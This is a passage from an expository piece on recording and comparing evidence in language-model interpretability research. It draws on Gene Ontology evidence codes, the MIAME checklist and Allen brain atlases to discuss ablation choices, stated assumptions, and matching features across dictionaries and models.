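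Lan and colleagues attribute the conflict to methods that made the two papers incomparable. But Wu and colleagues describe the task and architecture as identical in all three papers, so recording the model and data would not have exposed the mismatch. These details about the evidence might have:

| Detail to record | What it would have revealed |
|---|---|
| Scope of each claim | The evidence was strong for single neurons and weaker for how they combine |
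| What remains unexplained | The matrix product accounted for only 11% of the variance in most of the neurons Chughtai and colleagues studied, and 12% had no explanation |
| What the test shows when the explanation is false | Stander and colleagues' interventions give similar results on a network that cosets cannot explain |
| Failed replications | Stander and colleagues could not find the matrix lookup or multiplication |

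Wu and colleagues found the third of these only by repeating the interventions themselves. An unexplained result from Chughtai and colleagues also proved useful: networks learned one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size. According to Wu and colleagues, the common kind needs at least 25 neurons and the rare kind at least 100.

### Evidence codes in the Gene Ontology

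These are some of the main evidence codes in Gene Ontology annotations, with typical examples.

| Code | Inferred from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| IDA | direct assay | a purified enzyme carries out the reaction in a test tube |
| IMP | mutant phenotype | cells with a damaged copy of the gene cannot repair their DNA |
| IGI | genetic interaction | damaging two genes together has an effect that neither has alone |
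| ISS | sequence or structural similarity | a curator judges that the protein resembles one that biologists have tested |
| IEA | electronic annotation | a program assigns the term and no curator checks the individual case |
| HDA, HMP, HGI | high-throughput versions of the first three | one experiment locates thousands of proteins in the cell |

The consortium added the high-throughput codes in 2018. Until then, a result from a survey of thousands of proteins could have the same code as a result from a careful study of a single protein. A few large experiments supply so many of the annotations that users needed an easy way to find and exclude those annotations.

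Codes also help users avoid circular reasoning. Someone testing a program that predicts a protein's function from its sequence should leave out annotations that were inferred from sequence. Another code, ND, means that a curator looked for evidence about a gene and found none, which distinguishes that gene from one that nobody has looked up.

A Gene Ontology evidence code does not show which assay the biologists used, how large the effect was, or whether anyone has repeated the experiment. The codes also do not rank annotations by quality, though people often treat IEA (Inferred from Electronic Annotation) as the least reliable. *Quality of Computationally Inferred Gene Ontology Annotations* (Škunca, Altenhoff and Dessimoz, 2012) compared electronic annotations in old releases with experimental results added later. The electronic annotations were about as reliable as those curators had inferred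 without using experiments.

The Evidence and Conclusion Ontology (ECO) has more than 1,500 terms, compared with about two dozen codes in the Gene Ontology, according to *ECO, the Evidence & Conclusion Ontology* (Giglio, Tauber and colleagues, 2019). Its terms form a hierarchy, so a curator can name a specific assay and a user can still search for all direct assays. ECO also separates the evidence from the way someone drew the conclusion. The Gene Ontology code IEA does not separate them. It shows that a program assigned the term but not what the program based it on.

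Interpretability would also need to separate the kind of evidence from the method used to reach a conclusion. "Ablation" is a kind of evidence, while "written by a language model" describes a method. A model can write a label from activating passages, from the results of an intervention, or from both.

### MIAME and whether anyone could reuse the data

Lan and colleagues cite MIAME, a checklist for microarray experiments, as a precedent for guidelines in interpretability. Brazma, Hingamp and colleagues (2001) proposed the checklist in *Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment*. It lists six kinds of information to report: the experimental design, the array design, the samples, the procedure for applying samples to arrays, the measurements, and the normalisation method. The Nature journals and others soon required authors to comply.

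Authors also needed a file format. MAGE-ML, published in 2002, was based on XML, a text format that marks up each item with nested tags, and on a detailed model of every object in a microarray experiment. It could describe almost any experiment, but a laboratory needed a programmer to produce the files. *A Simple Spreadsheet-Based, MIAME-Supportive Format for Microarray Data* (Rayner, Rocca-Serra and colleagues, 2006) described it as impractical for laboratories without dedicated bioinformatics support and proposed a replacement, MAGE-TAB, which uses tables that biologists can edit in a spreadsheet. In the main table, each row traces a sample through the experiment to its data file.

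The format became much easier to use, but many authors still did not share their data. Piwowar (2011), in *Who Shares? Who Doesn't?*, searched for the data behind 11,603 articles from 2000 to 2009 on studies that produced microarray measurements. She found datasets in the main public databases for 25% of them. That proportion rose from under 5% in 2001 to 30–35% in 2007–2009.

*Repeatability of Published Microarray Gene Expression Analyses* (Ioannidis, Allison and colleagues, 2009) describes how two teams of analysts tried to reproduce one table or figure from each of 18 articles published in Nature Genetics in 2005 and 2006. They reproduced two, partly reproduced six, and failed with ten. Most of the failures were due to missing data. Where the teams got different numbers, the cause was usually an incomplete description of the data or of how they were processed.

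This is a small sample from one journal, and most of the failures show that authors did not follow the checklist, not that it was useless. But the partial successes point to a weakness in MIAME itself, which let authors describe their processing in prose and leave out a step that changed the numbers. Running the original code would have avoided much of this problem.

When data are available, other people can find serious mistakes. *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009) re-examined several papers that used microarrays to predict which cancer drugs would help a patient. It found simple errors, such as data shifted by one row, in work that clinical trials were already using to assign treatments. A completed checklist would not have prevented the shift, because shifted data still fill every required field.

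### Assumptions that papers do not state

A causal claim about a model also depends on assumptions. Suppose that patching an attention head changes the answer, and a researcher concludes that the head normally helps to produce it. This assumes, among other things, that the patch did not activate a pathway that is usually dormant. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, call such conditions identification assumptions and argue that papers should state them. (This Lin is not the creator of Neuronpedia.)

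They audited ten interpretability papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probes and related methods, using four questions.

| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and give the basis for it? | 0 | 2 made an explicit claim without a basis | 8 only implied one |
| Does the main text state the assumptions? | 0 had a dedicated section | 6 | 4 |
| Does the paper test whether its claim could be false? | 0 | 3 | 7 |
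| Does it use a validation score as causal support without stating the assumptions? | 5 | 3 | 2 |

A validation score can be a circuit's faithfulness or the effect of an ablation. The two papers that clearly separated such scores from the assumptions behind them were both about how validation can fail. In one, patching the direction that seemed to represent a feature had the expected effect, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it.

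Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand and only one person coded them, so the counts can't show how common the problem is. They also had two people code 30 papers, but only from titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. Lin and Liu report that none of the 30 had a dedicated section on assumptions, but the coders couldn't have determined that from an abstract.

The two coders also disagreed a lot. On whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, they gave the same answer for 57% of papers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is

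$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.26, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 42% agreement. A database field that says "assumptions: partly stated" would therefore be unreliable. It would be better to store the assumptions themselves.

Lin and Liu's proposed rules would provide that text. Authors would say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, and number its assumptions. For each main assumption, they would give a test, an analysis of what happens if it is violated, or a result that would count against it. They would also explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might respond with boilerplate.

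### How the choice of ablation affects the result

Even "ablation" is too broad a term for an evidence record. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) identifies six choices that define an ablation of a circuit.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | attention heads, MLPs, neurons, features |
| Type of component | a part, a connection between two parts, or a whole path |
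| Replacement value | zero, an average, noise, or an activation from another prompt |
| Token positions | all, or only some |
| Direction | damage a normal run, or restore a damaged one |
| Set | the circuit, or everything outside it |

A comparison of seven earlier studies found that no two had made the same six methodological choices. GPT-2's name-completion circuit recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name in the original measurement, but other reasonable choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

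The result also depends on the averaging method. Suppose the right name's logit exceeds the wrong name's by 4 on one prompt and 1 on another in the full model, and by 3 and 2 in the circuit. Dividing the circuit's total by the full model's gives $5/5 = 100\%$. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%.

Different ablations can also test different things. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny network, built from a known program, that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position. Replacing its activation with one from another text preserves this information, so the connection seems unnecessary, but replacing the activation with zero removes the information, so the connection seems essential. Both results are correct, so a circuit diagram is incomplete without the replacement value.

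Seth and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues' paper for the claim that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods, which is why their toolkit reports several ablations. The paper's main comparison of methods shows a weaker effect. Three methods that used or approximated replacement from another prompt had failed to fully recover a "true" circuit defined by zero replacement. When Miller and colleagues defined the true circuit by the methods' own kind of replacement, all three recovered it perfectly and so tied.

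Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found clear reversals between individual circuits. They took pairs of circuits of equal size and tested which one better reproduced the model's answers on new prompts. They then measured how often the worse circuit scored higher on a standard faithfulness measure, which is based on the difference between output probabilities. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which this happened, for circuits made by editing published ones.

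| Task | Activation from another prompt | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a name | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Choosing a later year | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Completing Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Completing an acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

Every column used the same circuits, so only the replacement value changed. But Geng and colleagues judged which circuit was better by running both with activations from other prompts, which gives the first column an advantage. The higher figures in the other columns partly measure disagreement between two kinds of ablation, so they don't prove that zero or average replacement is wrong.

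The first column is harder to dismiss because both measurements used the same kind of replacement. The problem was also worse for circuits found by four automatic methods, where the worse circuit scored higher in 13–24% of pairs. Restoring some of the model's original signals reversed 96 of 100 selected errors, which suggests the replaced activations had disturbed the parts that remained.

Some rankings of methods stay the same when the replacement value used in ablation changes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compared two ways to find backup attention heads, which take over when other heads fail. A method scores 1 if it ranks every backup head above every other head. Ablating one head at a time scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the replacement value, while the paper's own method scored between 0.94 and 0.97. Researchers can't tell a stable ranking from a fragile one unless the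 record includes results for more than one replacement value.

### Continuous review and tracked claims

Much of the evidence about a published claim appears after the paper, often where few people will find it. Lan and colleagues mention a forum comment in which a researcher retested the GPT-2 name circuit with a stricter method and recovered only a fraction of the original effect. Someone searching for the circuit's published score might not see that comment.

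One proposal is a public platform for "continuous reviewing", where researchers could post replications, negative results, partial results and criticisms at any time and attach them to a specific claim or plot. Contributors would build a public record of their reviews, which might encourage work that currently does little for a career. Over time, the community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, each with a page for the arguments and experiments for and against it.

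The platform would also track what each claim depends on. A user could click on a claim to see the experiments, assumptions and other claims that support it, and then see what supports those. If an assumption turned out to be false, the platform would mark the claims that depended on it as doubtful and alert the people following them. Because researchers may disagree about what a claim depends on, each could keep a separate version of the dependency graph.

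Lan and colleagues also suggest that software could calculate how likely a claim is to be true from weights on its supporting evidence. They present these probabilities as suggestions for people to check. That caution is justified, since the weights would come from individual judgements or language models, and a precise-looking probability could hide how subjective the weights were. The dependency links would be useful even without the probabilities.

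The platform is only a proposal, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet found the active users it would need. In the dispute over permutations, researchers could have used it to attach the failed replication directly to the claim about matrix multiplication, but somebody would still have had to work out how to reconcile the two papers.

They warn against treating guidelines as a definitive test of quality, because a study that passes a checklist can give "a false sense of rigor". They want guidelines to be minimal, open to revision and only one consideration among many. MIAME's history and the dispute over permutations both support the warning. Both papers in that dispute had ablations, comparisons across many networks and public code, so they would have done well on most checklists.

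### A feature claim with separate evidence

The following record for the blue feature is the author's own illustration. No existing database uses this format, and all the values are invented. It begins by splitting the original finding into two claims, because they need different evidence:

- **C1:** Feature 4,127 activates on the word "blue".
- **C2:** Feature 4,127 pushes the model towards naming blue objects.

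| Entry | Kind of evidence | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Activating examples | C1 | "Blue" appears in 48 of the 50 passages with the strongest activation, and in 19 of 50 with weak activation |
| E2 | Model-written label | C1 | "The word blue", with a score of 0.71 on new text |
| E3 | Ablation | C2 | The logit difference between "blue" and "red" falls by 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random features |
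| E4 | Steering | C2 | The share of completions that name a blue object rises from 4% to 37%, but stronger steering produces nonsense |
| E5 | Replication of E3 by another group | C2 | On 200 new prompts, the difference falls by 0.3, compared with 0.1 for random features |
| E6 | Negative result | C1 | The feature is active in only 4 of 60 passages where "blue" means sad |

Each row summarises a longer entry. The one for the ablation might look like this:

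```json
{
  "id": "E3",
  "claim": "C2",
  "kind": "ablation",
  "granularity": "dictionary feature",
  "component": "single part",
  "replacement": "average over 10,000 tokens",
  "positions": "all tokens",
  "direction": "damage a normal run",
  "set": "the feature itself",
  "metric": "logit(blue) - logit(red), averaged over prompts",
  "prompts": "blue-objects-v1, 200 prompts",
  "drop": 0.8,
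  "control": {"random_features": 50, "mean_drop": 0.1},
  "assumes": ["no backup feature takes over"],
  "would_count_against": "a drop no larger than the control",
  "derived_from": []
}
```

The real entry would also include the full address of the model and feature and a link to the code. A second ablation that set the activation to zero would get its own entry.

The `derived_from` field prevents double counting. The language model wrote the label in E2 after reading the passages in E1, so the two entries are not independent. If the text sample for E1 turned out to be faulty, a program could mark both entries as doubtful and leave the ablation and steering results alone.

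The negative result shows that C1 is too broad. The researchers could publish a narrower claim, that the feature activates on "blue" when the word refers to the colour, and link C1 to it. They should keep E6 attached to both claims, because it is evidence against C1 and for the new claim.

The replication supports C2 but found a much smaller effect. Recording only "replicated: yes" would hide this, so the entry needs the new effect size and the prompts used to measure it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of why the data matter. A feature for refusing requests, identified in chat transcripts, failed to generalise to ordinary web text. A replication on more chat transcripts might not have revealed this.

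The record also needs an equivalent of the Gene Ontology's ND code. If nobody has steered with a feature, the steering entry should read "not tested". If somebody has tried and seen no change, the entry should give the steering strength, the number of prompts and the smallest effect the test could have detected.

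## Common reference frames: the Allen atlases and the matching of features across models

The evidence record for feature 4,127 covers one dictionary of one model. If another group finds a blue feature in a different model, somebody has to decide whether the two features are the same before reusing the label or the test results. Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they compare brains, because no two have exactly the same shape. They deal with it by mapping measurements into a shared reference frame. For the mouse, that frame usually comes from the Allen Institute, which also helped start NWB.

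### The Allen mouse atlases

The institute's first atlas shows where about 20,000 genes are active in the adult mouse brain. Lein, Hawrylycz and colleagues (*Genome-wide atlas of gene expression in the adult mouse brain*, 2007) used in situ hybridization, which stains the cells where one chosen gene is active. Each gene had its own series of stained slices, so the researchers had to align images from many animals. The mice belonged to an inbred strain with little variation between individuals, which made the alignment much easier.

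Software fitted each gene's images to a reference atlas. Users could then search by brain region, or by position on a grid spaced at 100 to 300 micrometres. For example, Lein and colleagues started with three genes known to be active in oligodendrocytes, the cells that insulate nerve fibres, and found many other genes with the same spatial pattern. The search needed only positions, so it also worked for genes that nobody had studied.

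The three-dimensional version of that atlas became the first Common Coordinate Framework (CCF). *The Allen Mouse Brain Common Coordinate Framework* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2020) describes the third version, CCFv3. According to *An extended and improved CCFv3 annotation and Nissl atlas*, CCFv3 has become a standard for neuroscientists who study mice. The US BRAIN Initiative's census of cell types maps its mouse data to CCFv3, and *A guide to the BRAIN Initiative Cell Census Network data ecosystem* notes that the European research platform EBRAINS uses it too.

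### How registration works

Registration means warping an image of one brain until it fits a template. Wang and colleagues built their template from 1,675 young adult mice. They imaged each brain every 100 µm and mirrored each hemisphere to make the atlas symmetrical, which gave them 3,350 sets of images. Then they repeated two steps:

1. Warp every brain to fit the current template, and average the warped images.
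2. Average the warps themselves, reverse the result, and apply it to the new image. This step is meant to keep the template from being biased towards the shape it started with.

They stopped when the average warp had stabilized. The final template has about 506 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels), each 10 µm across. It shows some details more clearly than any single brain does, such as the patches of cortex that each process signals from one whisker.

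Anatomists then assigned every voxel to a structure. They could see some borders in the template. To find the others, they overlaid images from other mice showing gene activity, stained cells and traced nerve fibres.

A laboratory with a new brain runs software that computes a deformation field, which gives the matching template position for each point in the laboratory's image. Once the measurements are in template coordinates, reading off a region is a matter of addition:

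$$S_R = \sum_{v:\,L(v)=R} s(v).$$

Here $s(v)$ is the signal in voxel $v$, and $L(v)$ is the voxel's region label. Because the labels are separate from the measurements, anatomists can redraw a border without warping the brains again. The deformation field can also be inverted, so a laboratory can draw the atlas's borders on its original image.

### What the mouse frame loses

Registration is never exact. *Enhanced and unified anatomical labeling for a common mouse brain atlas* (Chon, Vanselow and colleagues, 2019) reports an average error of 65 µm, or more than six voxels, for its own registration method, with a standard deviation of 40 µm, based on 13 landmarks in six brains. The deepest layer of the cortex is 20 to 30 µm thick, so an average error could place one of its cells in a neighbouring structure.

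Lein and colleagues' automated search for genes specific to each region missed *Agrp*, a well-known marker of the hypothalamus, because image artefacts interfered with registration or with detecting the stain.

The template also doesn't show how much individual brains vary. The 1,675 brains had volumes from 359 to 545 mm³, with a mean of 435. The template is about 15% larger than the average brain because Wang and colleagues had matched an earlier version to an older reference brain, and CCFv3 kept that size. Warping an image to fit the template changes distances, so researchers have to measure lengths and volumes in the original image. Because the template's position relative to the skull is unknown, Wang and colleagues advise against using it to decide where to insert a probe.

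They also did not systematically check the region borders against individual brains. A coordinate in CCFv3 can therefore be accurate even if its region name is wrong.

### Two sets of names and borders

Many neuroscientists use a different atlas, by Franklin and Paxinos, which began as drawings of brain slices. The primary motor cortex is M1 in Franklin-Paxinos and MOp in the Allen atlas. A table of synonyms can match the names, but the two atlases also put the borders between regions in different places.

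Chon and colleagues tried to unify the Allen and Franklin-Paxinos atlases by redrawing the Franklin-Paxinos regions on the Allen template. They aligned the drawings by hand, then adjusted them using a brain-scan atlas and 14 lines of mice in which particular cell types glow. This let them measure the overlap between two versions of a region, $A$ and $B$, with the Dice coefficient, $2|A \cap B| / (|A| + |B|)$, which is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that do not overlap.

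| Region | Franklin-Paxinos and CCFv3 | Franklin-Paxinos and the older Allen atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Whole isocortex | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Motor cortex | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Primary motor cortex | 0.49 | 0.69 |

The two atlases match on large structures but not on small ones. In the motor areas, CCFv3 differs more from Franklin-Paxinos than its predecessor did, because the Allen Institute moved the border between motor and sensory cortex.

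Some differences between the atlases are only in how finely they divide a region. The zona incerta, for example, is one region in the Allen atlas and two in Franklin-Paxinos. Chon and colleagues gave such subdivisions their own identifiers beneath the Allen region, so users can still compare results for the larger region. They created 501 new identifiers in all. But where two regions had similar names and substantially different borders, they kept the Allen identifier for both, so a program that compares only identifiers would treat those regions as the same.

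Their work put both sets of borders into one coordinate system, which makes disagreements between them easy to measure. It did not settle those disagreements, and it added another set of labels to choose from.

Even "CCFv3" does not fully identify a set of regions, because its labels have more than one edition. *DeMBA*, which describes an atlas of the developing mouse brain, used both the 2017 and 2022 editions, and the later one has finer divisions in the hippocampus and olfactory bulb. *AtOM, an ontology model to standardize use of brain atlases* addresses this sensibly by dividing an atlas into reference data, a coordinate system, a set of annotated regions and a terminology, with version details, so that a citation can specify which edition of the regions someone used.

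### The human atlas

The Allen Institute averaged 1,675 mouse brains for its mouse atlas but could not do the same for humans. *An anatomically comprehensive atlas of the adult human brain transcriptome* (Hawrylycz, Lein and colleagues, 2012) describes the human atlas, which began with two donated brains. The researchers cut tissue from about 900 sites in each brain and measured gene activity with microarrays. They later added one hemisphere of a third brain. They recorded each sample's position in a scan of the donor's brain, then converted it to the Montreal Neurological Institute coordinates that researchers commonly use for human brain scans.

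The levels of gene activity in the two complete brains had a correlation of 0.98, but a high correlation is unsurprising, since a gene that is very active in one person's brain is usually very active in another's. The correlation was 0.46 for differences between brain structures, which are the main reason to have an atlas.

The finished atlas has 3,702 samples from six donors. *Cortical type* lists five men and one woman, aged 24 to 57, and *Genetic influences on hub connectivity of the human connectome* reports that four of the six brains were sampled only on the left side. Six people are too few to show how gene activity varies with age or sex.

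Researchers also process the samples in different ways. In *Standardizing workflows in imaging transcriptomics with the abagen toolbox* (2021), Markello, Arnatkeviciute and colleagues identified 17 processing choices, including how to match samples to regions and how to put genes on a common scale. They ran three typical analyses with 746,496 combinations of these choices.

| Analysis | Lowest result | Highest result |
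|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the distance separating two regions and the similarity of their gene activity | −0.51 | −0.13 |
| How well known groups of genes fit the data (silhouette score) | −0.78 | −0.18 |
| Correlation between the main pattern of gene activity and a measurement from brain scans | 0.00 | 0.90 |

In the last of the analyses, most combinations of settings gave similar results, but a small group gave very different ones. A careful researcher could have chosen the settings in that group. How genes were normalised had the most influence overall. Every combination used the same samples and regions, so a shared frame does not by itself make results comparable. Markello and colleagues put all the options into one software package, abagen, which makes it easier to report which ones a study used.

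### Whether models have anything to register

Registration works on mice because every mouse brain has the same parts in roughly the same arrangement. This isn't true of separately trained language models. Swapping neurons 10 and 500 in an MLP, along with all their connections, wouldn't change the model's output. A neuron's number is therefore arbitrary, and there is no reason to expect two training runs to put similar neurons in the same place. Layers have an order, but layer 12 of a 16-layer model has no obvious counterpart in a 26-layer model.

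However, different models can process the same text. A researcher can run two models on a large sample and look for features that are active at the same places in the text. The text then serves as the common reference frame, as physical space does in a brain atlas.

### Matching features by what activates them

Researchers compare feature $i$ of model A with feature $j$ of model B by calculating the correlation $r_{ij}$ between the two features' activations across all tokens $t$ of the text. The formula is the same as for a label's score, with the second feature's activations in place of the label's predictions.

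The next step is to pair the features one to one so that the total correlation is as high as possible:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_{i\,\pi(i)},$$

where $\pi(i)$ is the partner of feature $i$. Here is an invented example with three features in each model.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| **A2** | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| **A3** | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The best of the six possible arrangements pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of $0.80 + 0.85 + 0.15 = 1.80$. Starting with A1 and B1, because 0.90 is the highest number, leaves A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, and the total is only $0.90 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 1.35$. With thousands of features there are far too many arrangements to try, but a standard method called the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one efficiently.

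The example also shows two weaknesses. A1 does not get its closest counterpart, because A2's score would drop more without it. And A3 is matched even though no feature in model B resembles it, so researchers need a minimum score below which they report no match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes a stricter rule for dictionaries trained on the same activations. The rule matches the features' encoder directions and decoder directions separately, and counts a pair only if it appears in both matchings and both similarities exceed 0.7.

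Different tokenizers complicate the correlation, because "token $t$" may not be the same piece of text in both models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) handles this by moving through the two models' tokens in parallel. Suppose model A splits "blueberry" into "blue" and "berry", while model B has a single token for the whole word. The program starts with "blue" and "blueberry" and adds A's next token because A's piece is shorter. Both pieces now contain the same text, so the program stops adding tokens and compares the activations on the last token in each.

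This rule is reasonable, but it can lose information. If model A's blue feature is active on "blue" but not on "berry", the comparison leaves out its activation. A record of a match should therefore state how the researchers aligned the tokens.

### Two runs of one dictionary

The easiest dictionaries to compare are two that researchers trained on the same activations with different random seeds. Their features are directions in the same space, so researchers can compare the directions without running any text. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, propose scoring a pair of dictionaries by

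$$\mathrm{MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{M} \sum_{(i,j)\in M} \frac{|\langle a_i, b_j\rangle|}{\|a_i\|\,\|b_j\|}.$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the features' decoder directions, and $M$ is a one-to-one matching. Each term is the cosine of the angle between two directions, ignoring sign, so a score of 1 means the dictionaries differ only in the order, scale and sign of their features.

For Pythia-160M, a small language model, the score reached about 0.80 with TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features on each token. This figure is probably optimistic, because Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest score. The score also depends on how common the features are, averaging 0.51 for features active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for the most frequent ones.

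Matched features with similar directions usually had similar labels. A language model rated the similarity of the labels from 1 to 10 for 20 pairs from each range of cosine similarity. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature of one dictionary had a counterpart (a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in the others. The average was about 75%, but many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few were in between.

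Unstable features tend to respond to fragments of words, punctuation or capital letters. The word "substring" appeared in the labels of 39% of them, compared with 11% of stable features. Removing unstable features also changed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones. Other dictionaries are less stable overall, and Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of all features stay the same across seeds. They advise researchers to publish a stability figure with every dictionary.

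Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs, taken together, occupy much the same region of activation space, so an unstable feature is not necessarily noise. Two runs can cover that region with different directions, just as two maps can cover the same field with grids at different angles. A standard could assign one identifier to the whole region rather than one to each direction in it.

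For stable features, a shared identifier could mean a direction that recurs. But it would need a fixed reference direction, because two features that each match a third may not match each other. A cosine threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees, so if feature X matches Y and Y matches Z, X and Z could be at right angles. Comparing every feature with one reference direction avoids this problem, which is also why neuroscientists register each brain to a template instead of to the previous brain.

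Gerasimov and colleagues built something close to such a template. They pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and made a new dictionary from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the model's activations nearly as well as an ordinary dictionary. But the extra training made some features less stable, which suggests that unstable directions are sometimes useful.

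### When one feature becomes several

Changing the size of a dictionary is more disruptive than changing the seed. A larger dictionary may replace one blue feature with separate features for blue skies, blue clothes and the word "blue" in names, which is called feature splitting. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Leask and colleagues, who showed that features vary with dictionary size and argued that features are therefore not natural units of analysis.

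One-to-one matching works badly when features split. Suppose a rare feature splits into $k$ pieces in a larger dictionary, each active on a different $1/k$ of the original's tokens and at the same strength as before. The larger dictionary has kept all the information, but each piece has a correlation of only about $1/\sqrt{k}$ with the original. This is 0.71 for two pieces and 0.58 for three, so matching with a threshold of 0.7 would give one match for a feature that split in two and none for a feature that split in three.

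Dictionary size also affects how well two runs agree. Song and colleagues created artificial data from 80 known features and trained dictionaries of 160 features on it. Each dictionary recovered the known features well, with a score of 0.95, but two dictionaries scored only 0.77 against each other because the spare capacity let them represent the same features in different ways.

Following the example of the zona incerta, a standard could give each piece of a split feature its own identifier and a link to the broader feature. Users could then add the pieces together when comparing dictionaries of different sizes. Atlas regions fit inside one another by design, but the pieces of a feature are not guaranteed to. Feature absorption, for example, can leave arbitrary gaps in the broader feature. Each link would therefore need its own evidence, such as the share of the broader feature's activation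 that the pieces together account for.

### Two versions of one model

When a company fine-tunes a model, the new version usually has the same layers and tokenizer as the old one, and its weights began as a copy of the old weights. Positions in the two versions therefore already correspond, and researchers need to find out which features changed.

The standard tool for this is the crosscoder, a single dictionary that researchers train on the activations of both versions at once. Each feature can then be compared across versions. Ognev and colleagues adapt a measure from this work:

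$$r(i) = \frac{\mu_{\text{old}}(i)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(i) + \mu_{\text{new}}(i)},$$

where $\mu(i)$ is the fraction of a version's total feature activation that belongs to feature $i$. If the blue feature makes up 0.03% of the total in the old version and 0.01% in the new one, the result is 0.75. A value near 0.5 means that both versions use the feature about equally, and a value near 0 or 1 means that only one of them does.

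An identifier could then follow a feature from one version to the next, with this number attached. If fine-tuning removed the feature, its identifier would stay in the database, marked as retired, as in the Gene Ontology. However, earlier methods with shared dictionaries, including crosscoders, choose the active features using all the models together, so they work less well if the old version is no longer available.

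A feature's test results should not carry over to another model just because its identifier does. Fine-tuning could leave the blue feature active on the same words but change how later layers use it, so somebody would have to repeat the ablation.

### Unrelated models

Using the same identifier for a feature in different companies' models assumes that those models learned similar features. Ronge and colleagues distinguish two versions of this idea. Strong universality holds that all models converge on the same basic features. Weak universality holds only that models with similar tasks, training data and architectures learn similar ones.

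According to Ognev and colleagues, matching separate dictionaries after training finds partners for only a minority of features. Their alternative is to train one dictionary for several models from the beginning. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given feature number, such as 4,127, is supposed to mean the same thing in all of them.

The dictionary is trained on activations from all the models as they process the same text. Each model's activations are scaled so that no model dominates, and the features with the highest combined activation are used for every model. In half of the training steps, the features are instead selected using only one randomly chosen model's activations, so that people can later use the dictionary with just one model. The dictionary is also trained to reconstruct each model's activations from the features of the others, which pushes each feature towards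 the same meaning across models.

Ognev and colleagues tried this with four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. The table shows how much of the variance in a model's activations each approach explained, averaged over the four models.

| Source of the features | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| A separate dictionary for each model | 83.1% |
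| The shared dictionary, with the model choosing its own features | 80.3% |
| The shared dictionary, using another model's activations | 74.9% |

Feature activations also correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models in the shared dictionary as in separately trained ones. Some of that agreement comes from training the dictionary to produce it, as Ognev and colleagues acknowledge, so they also tested each model on its own. The similarity of the labels is better evidence, because the training did not aim for it directly. One label per feature worked about as well as labels written for separate dictionaries. But this comparison covered only labels that had passed a test of clarity, so it does not show how many features have a label that fits all four models.

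*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar result with a different method. Small adapters translate each model's activations into a common space, where a single dictionary of 32,768 features represents each token with 32 of them. For any two models reading the same text, the overlap between their sets of active features (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) was about 0.6, which means they shared about 24 of the 32. The overlap was just as high for an OLMo model added after the dictionary was finished.

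This last result matters for a standard because a public frame is useful only if people can add models without renumbering everything. Ognev and colleagues can do this too, by freezing the dictionary and training only a new encoder and decoder. Similarly, registering another mouse to the Allen template does not change the template.

A shared dictionary can also create false matches by forcing every model into the same set of features. To avoid this, *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes one shared dictionary and a private one for each model's remaining features. A private feature would keep a local identifier, and the database could record that it has no known counterpart.

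For unrelated models, then, a shared identifier would mean "entry 4,127 of this shared dictionary, as read through this model's encoder". It would be a good reason to try the same label and tests on another model, but it would not show that the feature has the same effect there. It would also depend on which models the dictionary was built from. A dictionary built from four small models may have no entry for something only a much larger model can represent. Ognev and colleagues limit their conclusion to the models they tested.

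### Recording a match

In each of these cases, a database could store the match separately from the features it connects. The example record below uses invented values.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| First feature | full address of feature 4,127 |
| Second feature | full address of feature 902 in another model |
| Relation | first is broader than second |
| Frame | none, or the name and version of a shared dictionary |
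| Method | correlation of activations, one-to-one assignment |
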